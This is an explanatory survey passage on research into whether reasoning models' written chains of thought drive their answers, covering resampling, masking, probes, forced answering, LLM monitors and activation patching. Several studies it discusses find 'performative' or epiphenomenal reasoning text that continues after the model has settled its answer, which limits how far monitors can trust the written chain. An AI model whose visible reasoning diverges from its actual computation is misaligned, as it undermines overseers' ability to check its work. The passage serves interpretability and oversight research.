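In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to find the sentences that most influence a model's answer. They compared the whole distribution of answers before and after a sentence using KL divergence, which is zero if the distribution doesn't change. KL divergence can be above zero even when a step doesn't make the right answer more likely. Suppose 50 of 100 continuations give the right answer, 6, both before and after a step, but the step changes the number answering 5 from 40 to 10 and the number answering 8 from 10 to 40. The KL divergence is about 0.42, while the advantage, which measures the change in the chance of reaching the right answer, is zero.

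Bogdan and colleagues also compare a sentence with replacements that mean something different, which comes closer to testing whether the model needed that sentence. Du and colleagues object that this method becomes unreliable when a model nearly always writes the same thing, because there are very few different replacements to compare. Advantage is also least informative about whether a step is necessary in these cases, so neither measure works well for them.

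The potential, which Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, introduced at Apple, follows the chance of a correct answer along the whole chain. If c is the part of the chain written so far and x is the question, then

$$\text{pot}(c;x) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid c, x)$$

Bachmann and colleagues estimate the potential from 128 continuations at each point. The rise in potential across a step is the step's advantage for getting the right answer, so the two measures agree closely. However, Bachmann and colleagues focus more on how the potential changes over the whole chain. They proved that it rises on average in chains that end correctly. But on competition problems that the models didn't always solve, it rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the successful chains from six models.

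In 36% to 62% of successful chains, the potential jumped sharply within a short passage. Some of these jumps came at a recognisable insight, such as noticing a symmetry in the problem. Others came at a calculation that looks trivial to a person. In one chain, Qwen2.5-1.5B got through what seems the difficult part with only a small rise in potential, and the easy arithmetic afterwards was the real obstacle. This fits judges' trouble finding consequential steps.

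In some chains, the potential stayed near zero until just before the answer, then spiked. Bachmann and colleagues found that these answers were nearly always lucky guesses, and some of the chains included a statement that the answer was a guess. Late spikes occurred in 20% of the successful chains from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none from Qwen3-32B.

A stretch of steps where the chance of a correct answer stays flat is harder to interpret. The steps may contribute nothing, or they may include a long multiplication that the model always gets right but still has to do. Bachmann and colleagues also point out this ambiguity, and sampling more continuations can't resolve it.

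Hiding part of the chain gives more direct evidence about such steps. In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) first mapped each chain as a graph. Their software finds the mathematical expressions in the question and the chain, and links any two that share a term. In the cookie problem, a path would run from the 4 batches to 8 dozen, then to 96 cookies, then to 6. The researchers built graphs for 1,671 maths problems and used them to decide which parts of the chain to hide from a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text.

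Hiding all the linked expressions greatly lowered confidence in the answer in 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it changed the answer 70.9% of the time on average, while hiding everything except those expressions changed it only 10.3% of the time. On harder problems, the two kinds of hiding usually had similar effects, so the words describing how the numbers relate probably matter more there.

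This is good evidence that the models relied on the chain, but weaker evidence that they relied on the calculation. The linked expressions include any that match the final answer, so hiding them also hides the places where the chain states that answer, which is Garcia's problem again. In addition, OpenAI's o3 wrote all the chains, so the 15 models were tested on another model's chains rather than their own.

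Saha and colleagues also found that models gave higher probabilities to expressions on a path through the graph than to other tokens from the same chain. They take this as a sign that the models internally represent something like the graph. A simpler explanation is that a number already in the text is easier to predict than an ordinary word, and a path consists largely of repeated numbers.

### Steps that back each other up

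Suppose the cookie chain includes a second method: "Or share out the dozens: 8 / 16 is half a dozen each, which is 6." If an experimenter corrupts only this sentence or only the original division, the other method still gives 6. Testing the steps one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even if the model would get the problem wrong with both corrupted.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues call this the OR case, because either step is enough. In the AND case, the answer requires both the step and what comes before it, for example both the total of 96 and the instruction to divide it by 16. Editing one step detects the AND case but misses the OR case.

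Their True-Thinking Score therefore uses two tests. The first shifts the numbers in a step slightly while the earlier steps are intact, and the second does the same after corrupting the earlier steps. Each time, the researchers measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes, ignoring the direction, and the score is the average of the two changes. In idealised cases, where confidence is either 0 or 1, it works like this:

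| Role of the step | Change with earlier steps intact | Change with earlier steps corrupted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Decorative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues scored how much each written step affected a model's answer. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the steps of a Qwen 2.5 model scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Some self-checks also had almost no effect, with 12% scoring below 0.005 for Qwen 2.5 and 21% for Nemotron, another model. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct self-check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. They conclude that most steps are decorative, meaning that the model writes them but doesn't use them.

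The score doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers make the model answer immediately after the step they are testing. If the step is "Four batches of 2 dozen make 8 dozen", the model has to do the rest of the problem without writing any more steps. Its answer may be uncertain with either 8 or 9 in the step, and the step will then get a low score even though later steps would have built on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if this were happening.

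High scores also need careful interpretation. A perfect AND or OR step scores only 0.5, so a step that scores above 0.7 must change the answer substantially in both tests. A line that simply states the answer could do that. The score captures important effects that one-step edits miss, but it probably undercounts the steps that a model uses early in a chain.

### When the edit changes the process

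An edit can also make a model work differently. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied this using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, a typical chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed a number that a later step depends on, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641 or stayed with 541.

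Across the tested steps, the model followed the changed number only 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the sum from the previous line, it gave the original sum rather than the changed one about half the time. By the usual logic of corruption tests, this means the model often got its answer from somewhere other than the written steps.

Kang and colleagues then let the model keep writing after the edit, and labelled 60 of the results by hand:

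| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right sum without accounting for the error | 13.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right sum | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong sum | 3.3% |

For 252 + 175, one of the unnecessary steps turned a mistaken "+ 500" into "+ 500 − 325". This restored the correct total, 427, which the model seems to have already computed. When a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations, the share with errors carried through was higher, at 11.7%, but corrections were still by far the most common result.

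A model that corrects a mistake by redoing the addition is using its chain, at least after the edit. A researcher who looked only at the final sums in the hand-labelled sample could miss this and conclude that the model didn't need its steps, because nearly all the sums were right. Kang and colleagues add that even an explicit correction is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the addition or may have detected a mismatch between the text and an answer it already had.

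They suspected that the model uses a step normally unless it detects an error, in which case it gets the answer another way. To test this, they made the same change inside the network by patching activations at different layers. When they patched the early layers, the model mostly kept the original sum. In the middle layers, from 5 to 19, it mostly followed the changed number, as if the edit had come too late for it to switch methods. In the last layers it mostly kept the original sum again, presumably because the output was already determined.

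This pattern was clearest for the second addition and weaker for most of the other steps. GPT-OSS-20B may also be able to add three-digit numbers without writing anything, which would give it another way to reach the answer. On a problem it can't solve without the steps, it might have to follow the edited number or redo the work in writing. For easy sums, though, an answer that stays the same after an edit doesn't show that the model ignored the original step.

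## When does the model settle on its answer?

The model settles on 6 before it writes anything in the guessing chain about Beth's cookies, but only while writing in the sound chain. Researchers have tried to measure when a model settles on its answer.

If a model would give the same answer at the start of a chain of thought as at the end, the chain does not improve its score on that question.

### Three ways to follow an answer through a chain

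The commitment point is the step after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. One way to look for it is forced answering, which Ballon and colleagues used with their partial traces. The experimenter stops the chain at many points and asks for an immediate final answer each time. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. But the model can still compute something between the cut and the answer, so a right answer doesn't prove that it had the answer before the cut.

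A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. The experimenter records activations from many chains and trains the probe to predict each chain's final answer from the part written so far. One kind, the attention probe, works in outline like this:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{k \le t} \alpha_k h_k\Big)$$

Here h_k is the list of activations at token k, α_k is the weight the probe gives that token, and W turns the weighted average into a score for each option. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A probe doesn't interrupt the model, but it can pick up information that the model isn't using.

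The third method uses a second language model as a monitor. It reads only the text so far and reports which final answer the text indicates, if any.

The table shows invented results for the cookie problem.

| Text so far | Forced answer | Its probability | Does the text give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.40 | No |
| "Four batches of 2 dozen make 8 dozen." | 8 | 0.45 | No |
| "… 8 × 12 = 96 cookies." | 6 | 0.90 | No |
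| "… 96 / 16 = 6." | 6 | 0.97 | Yes |

The model can give the right answer before it writes any reasoning, commits to that answer after the second sentence, and states it in the third. Any of these three points could be reported as when the model "had" its answer.

If a probe or forced answering gives the final answer long before the monitor can, the model had an answer available that was not yet evident in its text. If all three methods improve together, the answer becomes evident in the text at about the same time as it becomes available to the model. A gap doesn't prove that the model had already settled on its answer. The model may have worked the answer out quickly only when forced to give one, or the probe may have predicted where the reasoning would end up.

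### Early answers to easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They took questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the much harder GPQA Diamond. They trained their attention probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on new questions from both sets. The monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could reply "N/A" when the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

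On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the models' final answers with high accuracy from the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps generating text as if it were still working the answer out.

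To put a number on this, they divided each chain into 5% intervals and compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy were rising:

$$\text{performativity rate} = \text{average of } |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

They also calculated the rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
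| DeepSeek-R1, forced answering and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answering and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the two accuracies rose at the same speed, not that they were equal. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 100% over the chain while the monitor's rises steadily from 20% to 60%, the rate is zero even though the probe is 40 points ahead throughout. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 is stronger evidence of genuine reasoning than the rate in this example because both methods started near chance. GPT-OSS's rate on GPQA Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux, so the contrast between performative and genuine reasoning is much less clear for that model.

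The probe's accuracy at the start of MMLU-Redux chains also depended on model size. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output), it was lower in the smaller ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. This fits the idea that a model settles on an answer early when it can answer from memory, because larger models remember more.

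Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains show the difference. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned option B a probability above 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question was about the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe's confidence in B, which would be right for Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions behave differently, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

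### Does backtracking show a change of mind?

Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label places where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered its answer. They then compared chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout with all the others. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of the 522 chains were in the confident group.

The confident chains had 0.020 of these turning points per step and the others had 0.045. The paper's abstract describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief, but they were only about twice as frequent in the less confident chains. Harder questions may also produce lower confidence and more reconsidering, without either causing the other.

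The timing within chains is even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. The same pattern didn't appear on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the window size. So a written "wait" is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changes.

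### The commitment boundary

A gradual rise in average accuracy can hide abrupt changes in individual chains. If ten chains each jump from uncertainty to a firm answer at a different point, their average will rise gradually.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for such jumps with forced answering. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition maths, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. After each sentence they closed the model's reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the probability p_i of the model's preferred continuation. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

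$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In the invented cookie results, the largest increase comes at the sentence that ends in "96 cookies", where the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.90. For gpt-oss-20b on the easier maths set, MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Many chains seem to go from no firm answer to the final one in a single sentence.

In some chains, the model reached other confident answers before the boundary and later dropped them. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306), and separate chains for the same problem tended to pass through the same temporary answers. Both findings suggest that the model was actually working on the problem in these chains.

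Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model family. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Much of this text is hedging and rechecking.

They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems. When they cut the chain at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, those rates fell to 27% and 72%.

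The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model still had the intact first part to rely on when the later numbers were wrong, but had no later text in which to correct the error when the earlier numbers were wrong. The later text also has some effect, since changing half of its numbers alters 28% of answers, perhaps because it restates the answer and the model copies the altered version.

The boundary also shows when a model *can* stop writing, which may be before it has finished the problem. A model that has just written "96 cookies" may be able to divide by 16 in a single pass if forced to answer. The written division then falls after the boundary, but a model allowed to continue may still take its answer from that division. Scalena and colleagues warn that their results concern the answer a model gives when forced, and that the later text could have other uses.

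They also dropped every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without one, and every chain that raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Their sample therefore excludes chains like the one about the New World Order, where the model starts out confident in the right answer. Across all questions, models probably settle earlier than these figures suggest.

### Stopping the chain early

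Software could save money by stopping a chain once the rest of it no longer affects the answer. Both groups tried this with probes, which take little enough compute to run while the model is writing.

Boppana and colleagues stopped a chain once the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. They report that this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 differ somewhat. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

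Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a model had reached its final answer, not which answer it had reached. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence that the probe marked as final saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The probe did better than cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length, so it was detecting something specific to individual chains.

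The probe also worked on kinds of problem it hadn't been trained on, though sometimes with little benefit. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. For other models and tasks the typical saving reached 55%, but on MATH-500 the probe for Gemma missed the boundary altogether in a quarter of the chains.

These savings are good evidence that models often write more than they need to get the same score. They are weaker evidence about when the model settled on each answer, because stopping early can correct some answers and make others wrong while barely changing average accuracy.

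### Flat and rising confidence

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, followed a model's confidence in the answer it would eventually give. If A is that answer, x is the question and r₁ to r_i are the first i steps, then the confidence after step i is

$$c_i = P(A \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

A flat line at a high level suggests that the model had its answer from the start, while a rising line suggests that the steps helped produce it. The researchers mostly chose tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting does little to improve accuracy, such as commonsense questions, and added GPQA as a harder test.

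Instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning changed it in 24%, though their changes were more often corrections. Distilled models, trained on a stronger reasoning model's chains, changed it in 65%. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply near the end of the chain, sometimes only at the last step, while the instruction-tuned models' confidence was mostly flat except on GPQA.

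Some of this difference may arise because the distilled models are bad at answering when interrupted, since their training examples always included a chain. Boppana and colleagues found some support for this. In distilled models, their probe's accuracy rose during the chain while the accuracy of forced answering stayed about the same, and they suspect the unfamiliar prompt was partly responsible. A changed answer could therefore mean that the chain led the model to a different answer, or that the first forced answer didn't accurately reflect the one the model had at that point.

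A flat line is also ambiguous, because a model may consider alternatives and then return to its original answer, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out. But if the answer to a question didn't change, the chain can't have contributed to the accuracy gain on that question.

### Answers before the chain begins

The strongest claim for early settling is that researchers can read the answer from the model's activations before it has written anything. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes work by Cox and colleagues, who trained probes to predict the answer from the last token before the chain. On most tasks the probes had an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the model's answer flipped in more than half of the cases. This shows that changing the activations before the chain can change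 the answer after it, which the probe results alone do not show.

Jo studied a single question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and a longer reasoning budget hardly helped. One typical chain discussed the weather and the effort of walking, briefly raised the possibility that the car might already be near the car wash, and moved on.

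Jo looked for the answer inside the model using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the model committed to an answer in writing, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of the time when it was given activations from unrelated prompts. It answered "walk" for five of the six responses in which the model went on to recommend driving, so those chains may have overturned an initial preference for walking.

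This is a small study, and much of the evidence comes from partway through the response, after the model had already written some of its reasoning. The oracle's performance also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In a check on 16 responses where it had access to the model's answer, it got 11 right when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but only 2 when asked what answer the model was going to give. The oracle is also a version of Qwen3-8B, so it might detect that the activations are about a car wash 100 metres away and make the same mistake as the original model, which unrelated prompts can't rule out.

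### Answers that form during the writing

The results for arithmetic are different. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model had to restate the equations, work out B and then work out A. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and counted a value as present once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy.

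For Qwen2.5-7B on problems like this one, the best probe before the chain read A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5%. During the chain, these figures rose to 97.4% and 100%. In eight other models too, B became readable well before A, and both only after the chain had begun. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, that variable's value never became clearly readable. Kudo and colleagues also swapped activations between problems and found that changing the chain's activations altered the final answer, while changing those of the original question did not.

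Garcia's maths results support the same conclusion, with fewer than 5% of answers fixed early. But a probe can fail to find an answer that the model can produce. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found this with sums of up to six digits. At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the digits of the result about 23% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the most common digit. Yet the models could often give the whole sum correctly when forced to answer at that point. The models may work out the digits as they write them, or hold them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

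Dalton also used forced answering to follow the sums through the chain. The study tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after successive stages of training on examples, on preferences and with reinforcement learning. Each version wrote chains for 77 problems with four- or six-digit numbers. Each then had to answer from parts of every chain, including those the other versions wrote.

Accuracy was often high before the chain, fell sharply after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. The model probably didn't lose the answer in the middle. If a chain for 252 + 175 has just reached "2 + 5 = 7", a model that has to answer at once may give 7 or some other partial result. Forced answering can therefore make a model look undecided just because the experimenter interrupted it partway through a calculation.

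Dalton counted an answer as settled only if it was correct at that point and at every later one:

$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{the answer is correct at every } j \ge k\}$$

Halfway through the chain, at most 18.8% of answers had settled in this sense, whichever version wrote the chain and whichever version answered. The maximum rose to 44.4% at 80% of the chain, and at the end the figures ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%. This measure tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model prefers, so a model that settles early on a wrong sum never counts as settled. The timing still depends heavily on the definition, since many of these models had settled before the chain began if settling means the first correct answer, but only near the end if it means the last change of answer.

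### Reading the next word instead of the answer

A probe may also pick up the word the model is about to write rather than its final answer. Suppose a chain of thought about a theft includes "It could be Anna, but she was abroad" and ends by naming Ben. Just before the model writes "Anna", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, so a probe at that position may pick up "Anna" rather than "Ben".

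Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with synthetic puzzles that have several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before a chain first mentioned a wrong candidate, using only mentions that came before the right answer was mentioned. At that token, they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

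For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy on the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the conclusion first named it, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

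When Han and colleagues added a weak artificial signal for the right answer to the activations, the probe detected it, so the low score doesn't mean the probe was incapable of finding a final answer. They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name changed to the new candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, so the model's next word can change without changing its final answer.

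The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, using attention probes over the whole chain so far, like that of Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer beat the strategy of always choosing the most common letter by 62.8 points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23.0. Even before the model had referred to any option, the final-answer probe had an advantage of 40.2 points. On questions that the model got wrong, this probe usually predicted the model's wrong answer rather than the right one, so it wasn't solving the questions by itself.

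The probes in *Reasoning Theater* worked from the start of the chain on the same kind of question, and the letter of the answer rarely appears in the text before the conclusion, so detecting the next word can't easily explain their early answers. That explanation is a more serious problem for a probe whose accuracy rises only a few tokens before the answer appears. Kudo and colleagues found this pattern for each variable, although in their problems the model may well be computing the value when it needs to write it.

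### How far do the findings fit together?

Differences in whether the model can answer without the steps probably explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 can recall the answers to many MMLU questions, so a probe can find them at the start. In the puzzles used by Han and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was at chance when it answered directly and got 51.1% right with a written rationale, so a probe couldn't find the answer before the model had worked it out. The same explanation covers the later answers on GPQA Diamond and in smaller models.

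Ability doesn't fully explain when the model settles on its answer, though. Qwen2.5-7B can surely add 2 and 3 without help, but the probes couldn't reliably detect the value of B until the chain reached it. The model may not do even an easy calculation until it has to write the result. The kind of answer could also matter. A model can lean towards one of four options because of a vague association, but it has to calculate a number. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore make early settling look more common than it is in open problems.

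When a model settles also depends on its family, and question difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Gemma settled much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmarks, and on GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's text lagged less behind the answer it had settled on than GPT-OSS's did. A result about when one reasoning model settles may therefore not apply to another. Only the companies that build closed frontier models can probe their activations, but if those models can answer more questions directly, they may also settle earlier on more of them.

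The evidence that models settle on an answer early is strongest for multiple-choice questions that a large model can answer from memory, where probes and forced answering give consistent results. For calculations, the evidence better supports the view that the answer forms during the writing, often in one abrupt step. To separate the effect of the task from that of the model and the probe, researchers would have to run the same models and the same kind of probe on both kinds of task. Han and colleagues tried this with two models, but their probes for the next mention failed to train reliably on the puzzles, and the comparison remains incomplete.

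## What changes inside the model when it writes steps?

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer. The main method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another run.

### How activation patching works

Suppose a model answers the question about Beth's cookies twice. In the scaffolded run, it writes "8 × 12 = 96 cookies" on its way to 6. In the direct run, the prompt asks only for a number and the model answers 8. A patching experiment then goes like this:

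1. Run the model with the scaffold and save its activations at every layer and token.
2. Start a direct run on the same question.
3. At one layer and one token, overwrite the direct run's activations with saved ones, such as those for the "96".
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and the model write its answer.
5. Compare the answer, or its probability, with that of an unpatched direct run.

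If the model now answers 6, the copied activations were enough to change the answer. The experimenter can also copy activations from the direct run into the scaffolded one. If the answer gets worse, the scaffolded run was relying on whatever the patch removed.

Many studies report the change in the log-probability of the right answer:

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{unpatched}}(\text{answer})$$

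An increase of 2.5 in the natural log of the right answer's probability multiplies that probability by about 12. That could raise it from 5% to 60%, or from 0.001% to 0.012%, and the second change would almost never show up in the model's accuracy.

Any patch disturbs the model, so the experimenter also needs control patches that cause a similar disturbance without the content of interest.

| Control patch | What it helps to rule out |
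|---|---|
| Random numbers of the same overall size | Any disturbance would have the same effect |
| The same kind of patch at other tokens | The model is equally sensitive everywhere |
| Activations from a scaffolded run on another question | The patch only tells the model to work step by step |

### One activation can restart the reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched hidden states (internal activations) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Llama scored 8.7% when answering directly and 84.6% when writing steps, while Qwen scored 19.8% and 89.2%.

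For each problem, Mehrafarin and colleagues copied the activations of one token in the model's chain into the last token of the direct prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half of the layers. Patching in this way produced the right answer at least once on 99.5% of problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. For Llama, that included all but six of the roughly 200 problems that its chain had got wrong. They conclude that the activations can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written chain fails.

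A problem counts toward those percentages if a single patch succeeds, and a chain of 150 tokens in Llama, which has 32 layers, allows about 2,400 patches. The average patch succeeded much less often. Llama's success rate was 19.6% for patches in the early layers and 31.4% in the middle ones, while Qwen's ranged from 24.9% in the early layers to 33.8% in the late ones.

The researchers also tested Llama on 100 problems, replacing successful patches with random activations of the same size. Only 20.7% of the replacements still gave the right answer, so most successes depended on what the patch contained. But there were about 65,000 successful patches, or 650 per problem, so random activations succeeded about 130 times per problem on average. Unless these successes were concentrated in a few easy problems, random activations might also have "recovered" most problems at least once.

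What Llama wrote after a patch is more informative:

| Text after the patch | Share with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

When the patched model answered immediately, it was hardly more accurate than with no patch (8.7%). The patches helped mainly when they made the model write steps again, despite the instruction in its prompt not to.

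In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears. Llama's original chain calculated 145% of 200 as 29. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote a new solution, in which 45% of 200 is 90, so there are 290 pears and 490 fruits in total. This looks more like a second attempt, though the right answer may have been hidden in the activations for "find". A model that usually solves such problems will often succeed at least once if it gets hundreds of new attempts.

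The locations of the best patches support the same conclusion. When the model had enough room to write, patching the best single location in the first quarter of the chain recovered 71% to 80% of problems, while no location in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. Patches from verbs worked 42% to 47% of the time, compared with 12% to 13% for patches from the numbers used in a calculation. The model is unlikely to store a result at an early verb, before it has calculated that result.

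The activations could hold a plan for this particular problem, which is close to Mehrafarin and colleagues' view, or a general signal to start working step by step. Using activations from another question would help to distinguish these explanations, because only a general signal should still work. The researchers report no such control. Either way, changing the activations at one token was often enough to make a model that answers at once work through the problem instead.

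### Features in two small models

The activations at a token consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each number usually helps to represent many different things. This makes it hard to say what a patch carries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are close to zero. The entries are called features, and ideally each one corresponds to something a person could name, such as a price or a unit. Its training minimises

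$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$$

where h_j is the strength of feature j. The reconstruction error is low when the autoencoder can rebuild the original activations from the features, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the features towards zero.

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used such features to study two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They compared a scaffolded prompt, which had three worked examples before the question, with a direct prompt, which had only the question. They took the layer 2 activations for the last token of each prompt and ranked the features by how much they differed between the prompts. They then copied the top K features from the scaffolded run into the direct run and rebuilt the activations.

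In the larger model, copying two features raised the log-probability of the right answer by about 2.5 or 3.2, depending on the autoencoder, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 12 or 25. Copying more features reduced the gains to about 1.8 and 2.4. In the small model, copying 20 features helped about as often as it hurt, with some changes in log-probability as large as 30 in either direction, and the average effect was often negative. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a size threshold above which chain-of-thought prompting creates features that cause better answers.

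As a baseline, the researchers copied random features. In the larger model, this often raised the log-probability more than copying the top-ranked features did. They take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many features. But if most features are close to zero in both runs, swapping a few at random should usually change very little. An autoencoder never rebuilds its input perfectly, so the rebuilding may have affected the answer. A control that rebuilds the activations without swapping features would measure this effect.

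Chen and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt. Feature 12 in one may not represent the same thing as feature 12 in the other, so swapping features between runs is meaningful only if the same autoencoder encodes both.

The paper gives no GSM8K accuracy for either model. The small GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues tested solved less than 5% of the problems with or without a chain of thought. The larger Pythia model is less than half the size of that GPT-3, so it probably gets nearly every problem wrong with either prompt. The features may therefore raise the probability of a right answer without explaining any gain in accuracy.

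The patch also comes before the model writes any steps, so the result shows, at most, how worked examples in the prompt change the way the model processes the question.

Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold also made the larger model's features easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted when the features were active. The average score was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but neither set of descriptions predicted much, since a perfect match would score 1.

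### An index of reliance on the reasoning text

Patching from the direct run into the scaffolded one tests whether the model relies on the reasoning text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned this into a score called the CoT Mediation Index. They replace the activations of the reasoning tokens with activations from the direct run and record the drop in the answer's log-probability, D_reasoning. They then patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, which gives D_control. At each layer,

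$$\text{index} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_{\text{reasoning}} - D_{\text{control}})}{D_{\text{reasoning}} + D_{\text{control}}}$$

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The researchers count any rise in log-probability as a drop of zero and set the index to zero when both drops are tiny.

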